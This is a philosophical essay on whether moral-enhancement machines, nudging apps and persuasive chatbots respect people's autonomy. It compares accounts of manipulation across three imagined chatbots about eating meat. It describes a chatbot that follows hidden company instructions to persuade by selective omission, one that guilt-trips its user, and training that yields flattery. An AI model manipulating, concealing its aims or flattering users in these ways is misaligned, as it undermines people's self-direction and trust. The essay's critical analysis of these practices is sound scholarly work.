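The example exposes a weakness in the earlier test of whether a judgement would have changed with different values. Ruth refrains from murder because she thinks it is wrong. With the God Machine running, she would have refrained even if she had thought otherwise, so she fails the test, although her own values produced the decision. A better test is what actually produced the judgement. The machine that decides about meat still fails this test, even if it happens to reach the same verdict as Ruth, because its processing produced that verdict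 rather than her thinking. The God Machine also almost never intervenes, whereas a deciding machine makes every decision. Persson and Savulescu can therefore be right about locked rooms without supporting replacement.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that the God Machine takes away freedom even when it doesn't intervene. Sparrow borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. The techniques that stop murderers could also control anyone's motives about anything, so the machine would have this kind of power over everyone. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's work. But they would also have the machine intervene if members were about to permit the killing of innocent people, so the assembly would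 control the machine only as far as the machine allowed. Sparrow's argument is stronger on this point, and it applies equally to any company or government that runs a machine that decides for people.

### Handing over a decision by choice

A machine that overrides a person's intentions may still respect their autonomy if they asked for it. In *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson imagine a phone implant in the year 2100 that detects and cancels intentions to do something grossly immoral. They compare someone who volunteers for it with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and live, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. They argue that the ropes did not reduce his autonomy, because he had chosen them after clear thought and because the desire they frustrated was irrational, as the song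 left him unable to imagine anything else.

Sparrow accepts cases like this within limits, and describes them as at worst the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one. They support replacing the user's moral judgement less than they seem to, because Ulysses had already judged that he should sail past the island, and the ropes only held him to that decision. Someone who resolves to follow a machine's moral verdicts hasn't yet made those judgements and doesn't know what they will be. That person is more like a captain who tells the crew to sail wherever they think best.

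The second reason is also risky on its own. Savulescu and colleagues count a desire as rational only if the person has all the relevant available information, makes no relevant errors of logic and vividly imagines every alternative. They conclude that when the desire to do wrong is irrational, the implant might not offend the autonomy of competent adults who never agreed to it. But very few desires meet that standard. Ruth's wish for a bacon sandwich certainly doesn't, and her wish to give up bacon probably doesn't either. If irrationality were enough to remove the objection, a machine could override almost any choice without offending autonomy. The argument that the machine respects autonomy therefore has to rest mainly on consent.

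A trusted adviser is a better model than a binding promise, because people take advice without knowing beforehand what it will be. Berber allows an autonomous person to delegate tasks to people or machines as long as this does not damage her capacity for self-direction. This limit is sensible, and it makes the amount of delegation important. Someone can still run her own life if she asks a wise aunt whether to report a colleague, but not if she asks her aunt about everything and always obeys.

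### Whether better conduct is worth the loss

A defender can also concede the whole autonomy objection and argue that the loss of freedom is worth accepting. In their review, Specker and colleagues quote David DeGrazia's advice not to "exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour matters a great deal however free it is. They also quote Savulescu and Persson's original article on the God Machine, in which the two say that having no victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom.

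Lara mentions this reply to the objection against drugs and brain stimulation but declines to assess it. The reply is strong when the harm is terrible and the machine's task is narrow. Few people would put a murderer's autonomy above the victim's life, and prison already restricts autonomy to prevent crime. The reply is much weaker as a defence of a machine that makes everyone's moral decisions. Most of those decisions are about things like whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, so people would lose all self-direction in return for a small gain in each case.

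The trade also depends on the machine being right. Harris points out that a machine able to draw the necessary distinctions would have to think for itself, and might decide to do something monstrous, such as making all future children blind to spare them temptation. Sparrow adds that any technology that could reliably change behaviour would attract governments that wanted a docile population, and that making people docile is probably easier than making them good. Both points count heavily against building a machine in the hope that it will turn out to be an oracle, though neither counts against the oracle itself.

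### Google Morals

In "Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference" (2014), the philosopher Robert Howell imagined an app that answers moral questions. Someone who wants a steak but worries about the suffering of cattle could look up what to do. Most of us are comfortable relying on an app for directions, but relying on this one seems troubling even if it is always right.

The user's belief may well be true, and if the app is reliable she may even count as knowing that eating meat is wrong. Howell locates the loss in her character. In a good person, a moral belief is tied to feelings, motives and other beliefs, so someone who thinks cruelty to animals is wrong also winces at it and notices it in unexpected places. A belief that comes from an app tends to lack those connections. Alison Hills described a related loss, that of moral understanding, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology"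 (2009). A person who understands why something is wrong can explain it and work out what follows in similar cases. If Ruth has only the app's verdict on pigs, she cannot tell whether it covers oysters, so she has to ask again.

In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch argues for deferring when someone else is more likely to be right. A person who insists on using her own judgement in that situation exposes other people to a greater risk of wrongful treatment for the sake of her own understanding. This seems right for decisions where others have a lot to lose. For example, a doctor who knows that she tends to underrate the pain of certain patients should follow a more reliable colleague now and improve her understanding later.

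Lara and Deckers' phrase "blind faith" is too harsh for deference of this kind, since the doctor has evidence that her colleague judges better. But while a driver can check a navigation app by seeing whether she arrives, Ruth can check a moral app only by comparing its verdicts with moral judgements that she or other people have reached independently. Sensible deference therefore depends on maintaining the ability to make independent moral judgements, which total deference would leave unused.

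### Losing the skill

Shannon Vallor considers whether people would keep that ability in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015). She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire moral skill by practice, much as they learn a craft. Factory machines took over the work in which craftsmen had learned their trades. Weapons that choose their own targets might similarly take away soldiers' chances to learn restraint, and robots that look after the old might take away families' chances to learn patience. Vallor also allows that technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed it to.

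The mechanism is plausible, and there is recent evidence of it in other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help them spot precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in about 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

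This is indirect evidence about morality. Moral judgement may be more robust than the skill of spotting growths, because people practise it whenever they quarrel with a sibling or decide whom to believe, and no one takes every such question to a machine. Its decline may also be harder to notice. A hospital can count the growths its doctors miss, but no similar count would alert someone who has stopped noticing that she humiliates her assistant. Berber observes that a machine could explain its verdicts, but doubts that explanations would build moral skill in people who take no active part in deciding.

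### When delegation could pass

These arguments suggest three conditions for handing moral decisions to a machine without giving up one's autonomy.

- **Revocable.** Ruth must be able to stop, and her later self must have a say as well as her earlier one. A cancel button isn't enough if ten years of obedience have left her unable to recognise a bad verdict, so she has to go on making some moral decisions herself.
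- **Limited in scope.** She should hand over a particular kind of decision for a reason she can state, such as a known bias or a lack of time. An open-ended promise to obey gives up self-direction itself.
- **Understood.** She should know roughly whose values the machine applies, how reliable it has been and who can change it. Otherwise she has consented to something she cannot describe.

Suppose Ruth sets aside £50 a month for charity and knows that she always gives it to whichever appeal has the saddest photograph. She asks a machine to choose the recipients for a year, reads its reasons every few months and can take the job back at any time. This arrangement meets all three conditions. She chose to delegate, and doing so helps her act on her considered view of what charity is for.

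Compulsory systems fail to respect autonomy, however good their verdicts are, and so do implants that control conduct without consent. A voluntary arrangement also fails if it covers the whole of a person's moral life, because after a few years she would have little self-government left, even if she chose it wholeheartedly.

Even Ruth's modest arrangement doesn't give her a moral judgement of her own about where the money should go. If a friend asks why the March payment went to a malaria charity, and she hasn't yet read the machine's reasons, she can only say that the machine picked it. By Lara's definition that judgement is not autonomous, although her decision to rely on the machine was. This hardly matters for £50 a month, but it would matter much more if the machine had told her to stop visiting her father.

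## Does a push in one direction fail to respect autonomy if the user can refuse?

Defenders of pushing can reply that people are free to refuse, which defenders of replacement cannot say. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this reply famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where they called their approach "libertarian paternalism". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein explains that nudges are libertarian because they preserve freedom of choice, and paternalistic because they can make up for missing information or for a bias in someone's thinking. He compares them to a GPS device, which suggests a route that the driver may ignore.

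Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", much as a GPS device directs a driver to the address she entered. But the designer of Ruth's meal-planning app chose the goal of its moral push for her, and did so for the sake of animals. In *Robotic Nudges*, the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin point out that nudging people to treat others better goes beyond paternalism, which aims to benefit the person nudged. The usual argument for nudging people to save for a pension therefore doesn't apply to nudging them to treat others better.

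### Three kinds of nudge

Lara distinguishes nudges that inform, nudges that prompt reflection and nudges that trigger mental shortcuts. Ruth's app could use all three. It could show beside each pork dish how the farmer kept the pigs. It could suggest that she plan her meals after lunch on Sunday rather than on the way home, when she is hungry. Or it could preselect the vegetarian version of every dish, so that she gets it unless she bothers to change it. Lara objects to the third kind when a designer uses it to steer people towards a particular moral view.

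The same arrangement can work in more than one way. Lara lists making apples more visible in a cafeteria among the nudges that simply provide information. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) discusses a nearly identical case, placing fruit in front of chocolate cake, and says it works through a mental shortcut because people tend to take what is most prominent. Both could be right, since some customers may not have known there were apples and others may take whatever is nearest.

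Triggering a mental shortcut isn't always objectionable. Borenstein and Arkin mention cash machines that return the bank card before the money, so that customers take the card almost automatically and are less likely to leave it behind. This bypasses reflection entirely, but everyone who uses the machine wants to keep her card. The pushes that Lara rejects must therefore be objectionable partly because they use a shortcut to move someone towards an aim that she may not share.

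### A robot for justice and a robot for calm

Borenstein and Arkin imagine a companion robot that plays with children. It smiles when a child shares a toy, looks disappointed when one refuses, and encourages children to play with others they hardly know. For adults, the robot might check its owner's calendar and suggest that she spend a free evening on an adult literacy campaign. They link these nudges to Rawls's principle that inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off.

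Borenstein and Arkin asked whether anyone should build such a robot, and they used Rawls mainly as an illustration. They also left open whether the nudges would be off until the owner switched them on, on until she switched them off, or always on.

Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, objects that Borenstein and Arkin never explain why a robot should encourage these attitudes and not others. Klincewicz would instead have the robot strengthen its owner's abilities behind moral judgement by prompting her to practise Stoic exercises. If the news is likely to upset her, the robot asks how much of it she can control. It asks her to imagine that a favourite cup has broken, so that she becomes less attached to her possessions. Epictetus recommended a similar exercise for one's wife and children, but Klincewicz would leave that out. The robot also asks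 whether she has reviewed her day, interrupts her when she broods over the past, and encourages her to think through the causes of her anger.

Lara objects that the robot for justice would lead people to accept its designer's aims blindly. He largely accepts the Stoic robot because it lets its owner reach her own conclusions.

The two proposals are more alike than this contrast suggests. Klincewicz admits that working on abilities is not completely neutral between moral theories, and says the prompts engage conscious thought but ultimately aim to change mechanisms beneath it. In the Stoic theory behind the exercises, people become more virtuous as their concern spreads from themselves to their families, their neighbours and finally all of humanity. Klincewicz hopes the robot will make people less parochial, which is also one of Borenstein and Arkin's goals. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*,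 Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) regard both robots as tied to a fixed moral framework that may not suit a user whose values are changing.

A prompt to reflect can also push the user in one direction. Suppose Ruth is furious about a news report from a slaughterhouse, and the robot asks how much control she has over what happened there. She decides she has none and goes to bed. Without the question, she would have written to her member of parliament. Lara warns that drugs for moral improvement might take away the anger that grave injustice sometimes calls for, and the same warning applies to this robot.

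Lara's contrast still holds for the method. Ruth can see that the question is leading and answer that she could organise a protest, but she can't answer a smile that way. The robot for justice could use a better method too, though. If Ruth has already decided to give more to charity and switches on a monthly reminder, the robot serves her own aim, and Lara would have little to object to. Such robots may be no less effective if they leave people room to think. Wen, Kim and colleagues found in an experiment with 119 people that a robot's moral interventions succeeded only when followed by a chance to reflect, whichever ethical framework the robot drew on.

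### When a default settles the matter

Defaults are a harder case because they come with no reasons, yet users can refuse them with one click. Suppose an app asks 100 users whether to add a small donation to their bill. When they have to press yes or no, 30 give. When the app preselects yes for a similar group of 100, 60 give, though all 100 are free to refuse and the other 40 do.

If the default put nobody off, the second group consists of 30 people who would have given anyway, 30 who gave only because of the default, and 40 who would have refused either way. If it annoyed 5 people into refusing, then 35 others must have given because of it to bring the total to 60. So at least 30 people gave only because of the default, allowing for chance differences between two groups of 100.

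Nobody can tell which 30 of the 60 donors gave only because of the default, since the app records all the donations identically. Asking the donors wouldn't help much, because someone who left the box alone can easily think of a good reason for giving and sincerely believe that was why she gave.

The 30 who would have given anyway are also a mixed group. Some read the question, thought about it and agreed, so the default made no difference to them. Others left the box alone out of habit and gave to a cause they would have chosen on reflection. The result matches their values, but their values did not cause it, just as Ruth's values would not cause a decision that a machine made for her, even if it happened to match them.

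Why defaults work also matters. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations with some experimental support. People may stay with a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they take it as a sign of what others do. A user who leaves yes selected because they think the app's makers have checked the charity carefully at least has a reason that concerns the charity, unlike one who can't be bothered to change it.

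### Presentation that adjusts to the person

The app in this example shows everyone the same screen. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for software that keeps adjusting what each person sees in response to data about her. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump treats all vehicles alike, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver misses it, works out a new route from her current position and the traffic.

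In a hypernudge, the software refines what a person sees in response to changes in her behaviour and circumstances, and to trends among all its users. It also sends data about her to the company, which can reuse them for other purposes. One change to the software can affect millions of people at once.

Software like this would keep asking the 40 people who refused. It could ask again on payday, or with a photograph, or with the news that a friend had given, and it could keep using whatever worked on similar people. Each person would be free to refuse every time, but the designer would need each of them to say yes only once. Suppose that each new attempt persuades one in ten of those who are still refusing. After seven attempts, about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) are still refusing, so about 21 of the 40 have given.

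Constant adjustment is not a fault in itself, since Google Maps adjusts its directions towards a place the driver wants to reach. Lara's argument that hypernudging cannot be transparent because it depends on complex learning algorithms seems too strong. Few drivers know how Google Maps calculates a route, but they know what the directions are for, and a company could tell Ruth what its software was meant to make her do and by what means. But the company can't tell her the means if it doesn't know them. The software might have detected that Ruth gives most readily when she is lonely, without anyone at the company noticing.

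### Freedom to refuse

The freedom to refuse is valuable. It separates Ruth's app from a machine that fines her for buying steak, and it let 40 people keep their money. But the locked room in Persson and Savulescu's defence of the God Machine suggested that having options is different from governing oneself. This is a problem for defenders of pushing too, because someone who could untick a box can still leave it ticked for no reason of her own.

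To refuse, the user must also be able to notice that something is influencing her and resist the easy response. Nudges that trigger mental shortcuts tend to work because people do neither, which is why Lara suggests that the freedom they preserve may be "minimal and insufficient". This objection is fair against a hidden and persistent push, but much weaker against a single visible box. A user who knows how defaults work, sees the box and decides not to bother with it has all the freedom she needs.

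A defender could add that many of the 30 probably had no opinion about the charity, so the default didn't override any of their values. This is a good reply for a small donation, but a poor one when the push concerns a conviction that governs how someone lives. Six months of preselected vegetarian dinners could give Ruth a moral outlook where she had none, and she would have done little of the thinking behind it.

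### Whether any presentation is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein's other main defence is that somebody has to arrange the options. A cafeteria manager must put something at the front of the counter, so he or she might as well put the fruit there.

Some influence is hard to avoid, but that doesn't justify any particular direction, because the same argument would support a default of yes and a default of no equally well. Designers can also often avoid aiming the influence. The charity app could require an answer and show the two buttons in random order. The order, rather than their own values, would still settle the answers of a few users, but nobody would have steered them toward either answer. In Schaefer's distinction, random order is like being moved by nature, and a chosen default is like being moved by another person's will.

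The cafeteria manager can't rearrange the counter for each customer, so she has to choose one order. Putting the fruit first is easy to defend if most customers say they want to eat better. But that defence depends on what the customers want, not on the fact that something has to go first.

### Telling people about the nudge

A designer might try to answer the objection by disclosing the nudge. Yeung imagines a sign at the cafeteria entrance explaining that many customers want to eat healthily but find it difficult, so the staff have displayed the healthier food more prominently to make people more likely to choose it. Yeung accepts that the sign might answer the charge of manipulation, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, but expects it to weaken the nudge. The philosopher Luc Bovens had similarly suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark".

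The evidence so far is against Bovens, at least for defaults. Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with covert ones, covering 15,855 participants and 117 measured effects. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. In the charity example, that would mean roughly 65 donors instead of 60.

This small advantage may not be real. It disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge, and their corrections for unpublished results gave different estimates of its size, two of them about zero. Some of the disclosures also included an explicit request to help the researchers. About 88 per cent of the effects came from defaults, and only two of the studies took place in the field with real consequences. The safest conclusion is that telling people about a default usually doesn't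 stop it from working, but researchers know little about the effect of disclosing other nudges.

This means designers can be honest about defaults without losing much, but the benefit to autonomy is less clear. If the app discloses its default and 60 people still give, the notice may have made some of them think, so that they now give because they agree rather than out of inertia. Or they may have skimmed the notice and behaved exactly as before. The number of donors is the same either way, so these experiments cannot show whether disclosure made the choices more the donors' own. A better test would be to ask the donors again a month later, with nothing preselected, and count how many still say yes.

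The wording of a disclosure also matters. Yeung considers two notices that Facebook might give about its news feed. The first says that the algorithm serves the company's commercial success, which tells users almost nothing about how the algorithm will affect them. The second says that the algorithm encourages users to favour the political candidates whom Facebook favours. Someone who read the second notice and kept using Facebook might have consented to this influence, but few people would read the notice. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts online would take 244 hours a year.

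### Order, framing, defaults and omissions in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot has to present its points in some order, and if Ruth asks whether eating meat is wrong, it may put the suffering of animals first and family custom last. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) treats the order of options as a plausible way of nudging, and discusses the effect of candidates' order on a ballot paper. Yeung notes that people who search the web tend to visit only the results on the first page or two. Framing works similarly. A chatbot can truthfully call the same farm "free-range" or mention that it sends its pigs to slaughter at six months old. A chatbot can also set a default, such as giving Ruth vegetarian recipes when she asks for a week of dinners, unless she mentions meat.

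Ruth can resist all of these to some degree by reading to the end, asking for another description or requesting a beef stew, but she can't resist an omission because she doesn't know what is missing. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking determined which posts people never saw. If a chatbot always leaves out the best argument for one side, the user has nothing to refuse, and the defence that she is free to refuse fails completely. Every answer leaves out almost everything, so the test is whether the omissions keep favouring the same side.

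Often nobody will have intended the tilt. Training may have left the chatbot with a habit of mentioning animals first. That habit isn't a push, because a push has to be intended, but it can influence users in the same way, and it can reach far more people than a waiter with a similar habit in one restaurant. It becomes a push if the developer measures the tilt and keeps it because they like the results.

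Open argument for vegetarianism is a different kind of influence and raises its own questions about manipulation. Order and defaults have some simple remedies. The developer can vary the order of the considerations between conversations, and the chatbot can ask Ruth what she eats before it plans her dinners. If it starts from a default, it can tell her that the recipes are all vegetarian and offer to include meat. She then learns the direction of the nudge while she is still deciding what to cook, as she would not from a sentence in the terms of service.

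## When is persuasion by an AI system manipulation?

A chatbot often pushes by giving arguments, so it is hard to apply Lara's complaint that pushes exploit mental shortcuts and so bypass deliberation. The complaint fits a preselected vegetarian dinner, but a chatbot that gives Ruth reasons and answers her objections keeps her deliberating. If the chatbot still fails to respect her autonomy, it must be for another reason. People who suspect such a failure usually call it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

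### Three conversations about meat

Suppose Ruth discusses eating meat with chatbots from three different companies.

The candid chatbot tells her it finds the case against factory farming strong. "Pigs suffer much as dogs do," it writes, "and you wouldn't accept this for a dog." Then it gives the best replies it can find: that an animal with a good life and a quick death may have lost little, that farming families depend on the trade, and that Sunday lunch keeps her close to her relatives. It tells her which reply it finds hardest to answer and asks what she thinks.

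A company that wants its users to give up meat has instructed its campaigning chatbot to persuade them without lying and without mentioning this aim. The chatbot describes the crates and the slaughterhouse accurately. When Ruth asks about a farm where the pigs live outdoors, it answers, "Those pigs also go to slaughter at about six months." It leaves out that they suffer much less before then, and it never raises a consideration against giving up meat.

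The reproachful chatbot is open about trying to change Ruth's behavior. When she mentions that she ate bacon on Saturday, it replies, "You told me you cried over that calf, and then you paid for another animal to die. I'm asking you to stop. I'd be disappointed in you if you didn't."

### Going around a person's reasoning

Many philosophers have held that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. A similar idea appears in the testing of AI systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

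Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses deliberation is too narrow if "bypassing" is taken literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that hypnosis, as people imagine it, might bypass deliberation completely, but nagging and guilt trips don't. If "bypassing" covers every non-rational influence, the definition is too broad, because dressing up for a date would then count as manipulation.

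*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that it is possible to manipulate someone without impairing their reasoning. It presents a series of cases, each of which forces defenders of the opposing view to weaken their claim.

- A doctor wants a very ill patient to refuse a treatment, so he tells her that 10 per cent of patients die and doesn't mention that 90 per cent survive. He causes no panic or compulsion in her, and only exploits a bias she already had. A defender can answer that he still stopped her from reasoning her way to what she wanted.
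- James will inherit when his cousin Jacques dies. He knows Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living, so he gives Jacques the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. Jacques reasoned correctly from his own beliefs. A defender can answer that James exploited a bad reason for dying.
- A candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which most voters oppose. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, wins, and starts cutting emissions. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons and acted on them. Green still seems to have manipulated them.

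Manipulators judge reasons by how well they influence people, and sometimes a good reason works best. In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. The manipulator builds trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. A friend who later found a diary describing the plan could reasonably conclude that all the good advice had been manipulation.

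A critic could reply that the concealed aim troubles us in the last two cases, not the arguments. That may be right, but the critic would be conceding Gorin's main point. If Green's voters reasoned well from good reasons, damage to their reasoning can't be what made her conduct manipulative.

### Hiding the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition explains what is wrong with the campaigning chatbot if a hidden aim is enough to make its influence hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. On the last reading, any unlabeled AI-written text would be manipulative.

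The reproachful chatbot is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Ruth can see what the chatbot is pushing her to do and how, just as parents can when a teenager nags them for a new phone. Klenk's software example is a subscription that the company makes exhausting to cancel, where the customer notices the obstruction and gives up anyway.

Susser and colleagues answer that overt influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion, as Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. But the reproachful message seems to be neither, since it gives Ruth no new argument and she can easily ignore it. Klenk also worries that their definition shifts responsibility to the victims, because if exposing an influence is enough to stop it being manipulation, people may conclude that users should just get better at spotting it. *DISARM-ing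 the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, makes the more cautious claim that manipulation is often covert.

### Tricking people into a fault

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to give her a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the ideal for it. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Her attention falls short if she focuses on something less important than what she overlooks. The campaigning chatbot can therefore trick Ruth without telling her anything false.

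Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standard. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and Noggle didn't want the definition to depend on who is right. Similarly, whether someone is lying depends on what they believe to be true.

Noggle's account gives odd results when the influencer's standards are bad. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely thinks people ought to fear another group does not manipulate them by stirring up that fear. Werner adds the case of a school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group, hoping to make her afraid and too flustered to think, because he believes she ought to be like that. Werner's most extreme case is Egon, who believes that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon can never manipulate anyone for his own ends.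 Similarly, a company that sincerely believed everyone who eats bacon should be sick with guilt would not be manipulating people by trying to make them feel that way.

### Applying pressure

The trickery account also doesn't easily cover the nagging teenager, who needn't mislead anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Their example is a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. The reproachful chatbot's threat of disappointment works in much the same way.

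Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, though. Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he drops the handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, and several define manipulation as trickery or pressure. Tests of AI systems tend to use longer lists of strategies. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, has 15 in three groups, which cover distorting or concealing information, exploiting emotions, and pursuing hidden goals.

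A list is practical, but it doesn't explain what its items have in common, and each item adds its own false alarms. People also can't reliably apply it to wording alone. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair conversation.

In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty attitude, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful. If Ruth sensibly decides that a bacon sandwich isn't worth another scolding, she gives in to pressure without acting against her better judgement.

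### Not caring whether people see their reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests that what manipulators have in common is that they pick a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The test is roughly whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had revealed no reasons. Someone trying to persuade Ruth honestly would drop an argument on learning that it gave her no real reason to change her mind, whereas Green would keep using it as long as it won votes.

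This single idea covers the guilt trip, the omissions and Gorin's cases. It also requires little benevolence from the persuader. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's actual benefits need not care about the people who read it. Emotional appeals can be non-manipulative too, since a photograph of a crate may help Ruth see what a sow's life is like.

Dressing up is a problem for Klenk's account too. Hardly anyone chooses a suit for a job interview to reveal reasons to the employer, so the account seems to count wearing one as manipulation. Klenk already accepts that lovers manipulate each other and parents manipulate small children, often without doing anything wrong, and could say that wearing the suit is also manipulative but not wrong. But then calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't show that it has wronged anyone. The critic also has to argue that the situation called for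 reasons, as it surely does when an adult asks for help with a moral question.

### Whose intention, when the persuader is a language model?

Several of these accounts depend on what the influencer thinks or cares about. We can ask a friend about this, or guess from what we know of people. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and that working out which ones a particular model has would be hard even if we agreed it had some. The same model will also argue against eating meat for one user and defend it for the next, so it is unclear which user it could think it is misleading.

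Some researchers look for states inside a model that play the role of beliefs and desires. *Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) defines deception by AI systems in terms of such states. Tarsney thought that methods for finding out what a model "really believes" were progressing, but that desires and intentions would be harder to identify. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that the law could treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes, based on a set of factors, without making AI systems legal persons.

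It is often simpler to look for the intention in the developer or in the company that deploys the model. This works for the campaigning chatbot, whose company wrote down its aim, but less well when nobody intended the result. Tarsney imagines a political campaign whose model writes a separate message to each voter, some of them misleading, without the staff knowing. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* compares training a language model to training an animal, because the makers' explicit intentions don't fully determine how it will behave. A developer who rewards answers that users like may end up with a chatbot that flatters users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing evidence that such flattery can have manipulative effects.

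We could still blame developers for not taking enough care, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as one way to loosen the requirement of intent. This seems a fair standard for blame, but we can't use it to tell which conversations were manipulative, since a careless company's chatbot may not manipulate most of its users.

The remaining approach is to judge a system by what its makers optimised it to do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) starts with incentives and considers whether a system's reward depends on changing people. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement may gain by making its users more predictable. Klenk's account also works without intentions if we look at function. A "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to, even if no engineer considered the matter.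 Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* accordingly treats the algorithm itself as the manipulator.

Developers optimise a chatbot for several things at once, such as accuracy, usefulness and user approval, and none of these is quite the same as showing people their reasons. Klenk admits that on this view all generative AI might therefore turn out to be manipulative, which would make the label useless, and leaves that problem open. Klenk's first idea for spotting indifference in a particular case is to compare what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

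Researchers could do something similar with Ruth's chatbots by inventing users who are unmoved by a good argument but easily moved by a bad one, and seeing which argument each chatbot settles on. They can restart a chatbot as often as they like and change one detail each time, which they can't do with a human persuader, who remembers the last conversation.

### Judging by where the person ends up

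Tarsney avoids the problem of intention by looking only at effects. Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move Ruth away from the choice she would endorse after seeing all the relevant publicly available information and having enough time to think. Tarsney doesn't assume that she would reason well, because someone else would then have to decide what good reasoning recommends, and could use that decision to impose their own values.

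The parallel test for beliefs compares a person's estimate with the one she would give if she had seen all the evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that shrimps feel pain, but would say 60 per cent if she were fully informed. A chatbot that raises her estimate to 90 per cent has misled her, even though it moved her in the right direction, because she is now 30 points from her informed view instead of 20.

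Measuring persuasion alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from good argument. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a chatbot that changed minds with good arguments would get the same score as one that changed them with threats.

But Tarsney's test does not depend on how the person reached her choice. Under this test, if a fully informed Ruth would give up meat, the campaigning chatbot has not manipulated her into giving it up, whatever it hid. The candid chatbot has manipulated her if it makes an honest mistake that leads her to the wrong choice. "Misleadingness", Tarsney's broader term for both deception and manipulation, describes what the test measures better than "manipulation" does.

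### What each account implies about the three chatbots

In the table, "yes" means that the chatbot manipulated Ruth.

| Account | Candid | Campaigning | Reproachful | What Ruth can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing reason** | No | No, as she weighs everything it tells her | Yes, if guilt took the place of thinking | Perhaps how far guilt moved her |
| **Hidden influence** | No | Yes | No | The company's instructions and what the chatbot left out |
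| **Trickery (Noggle, 1996)** | No, if the company thinks the balance is fair | Yes, if the company thinks the missing facts matter | Yes, if the company thinks the guilt is excessive | What the company believes |
| **Pressure** | No | No | Yes | Nothing important |
| **Indifference to reasons (Klenk)** | No, unless the company chose balance only because it wins people over | Yes | Yes, unless the message was meant to help her see a reason | Why the company, or the training, settled on this method |
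| **Effects (Tarsney)** | Only if it moves her away from her informed choice | Same test | Same test | What she would choose with all the information |

The pressure account is the only one whose verdicts Ruth can reliably check herself. She could discover some of what the campaigning chatbot left out by reading a defence of eating meat, but that wouldn't tell her whether it left those things out to serve a hidden aim or to be brief. To find out, someone would need to see the company's instructions or test the chatbot on many users.

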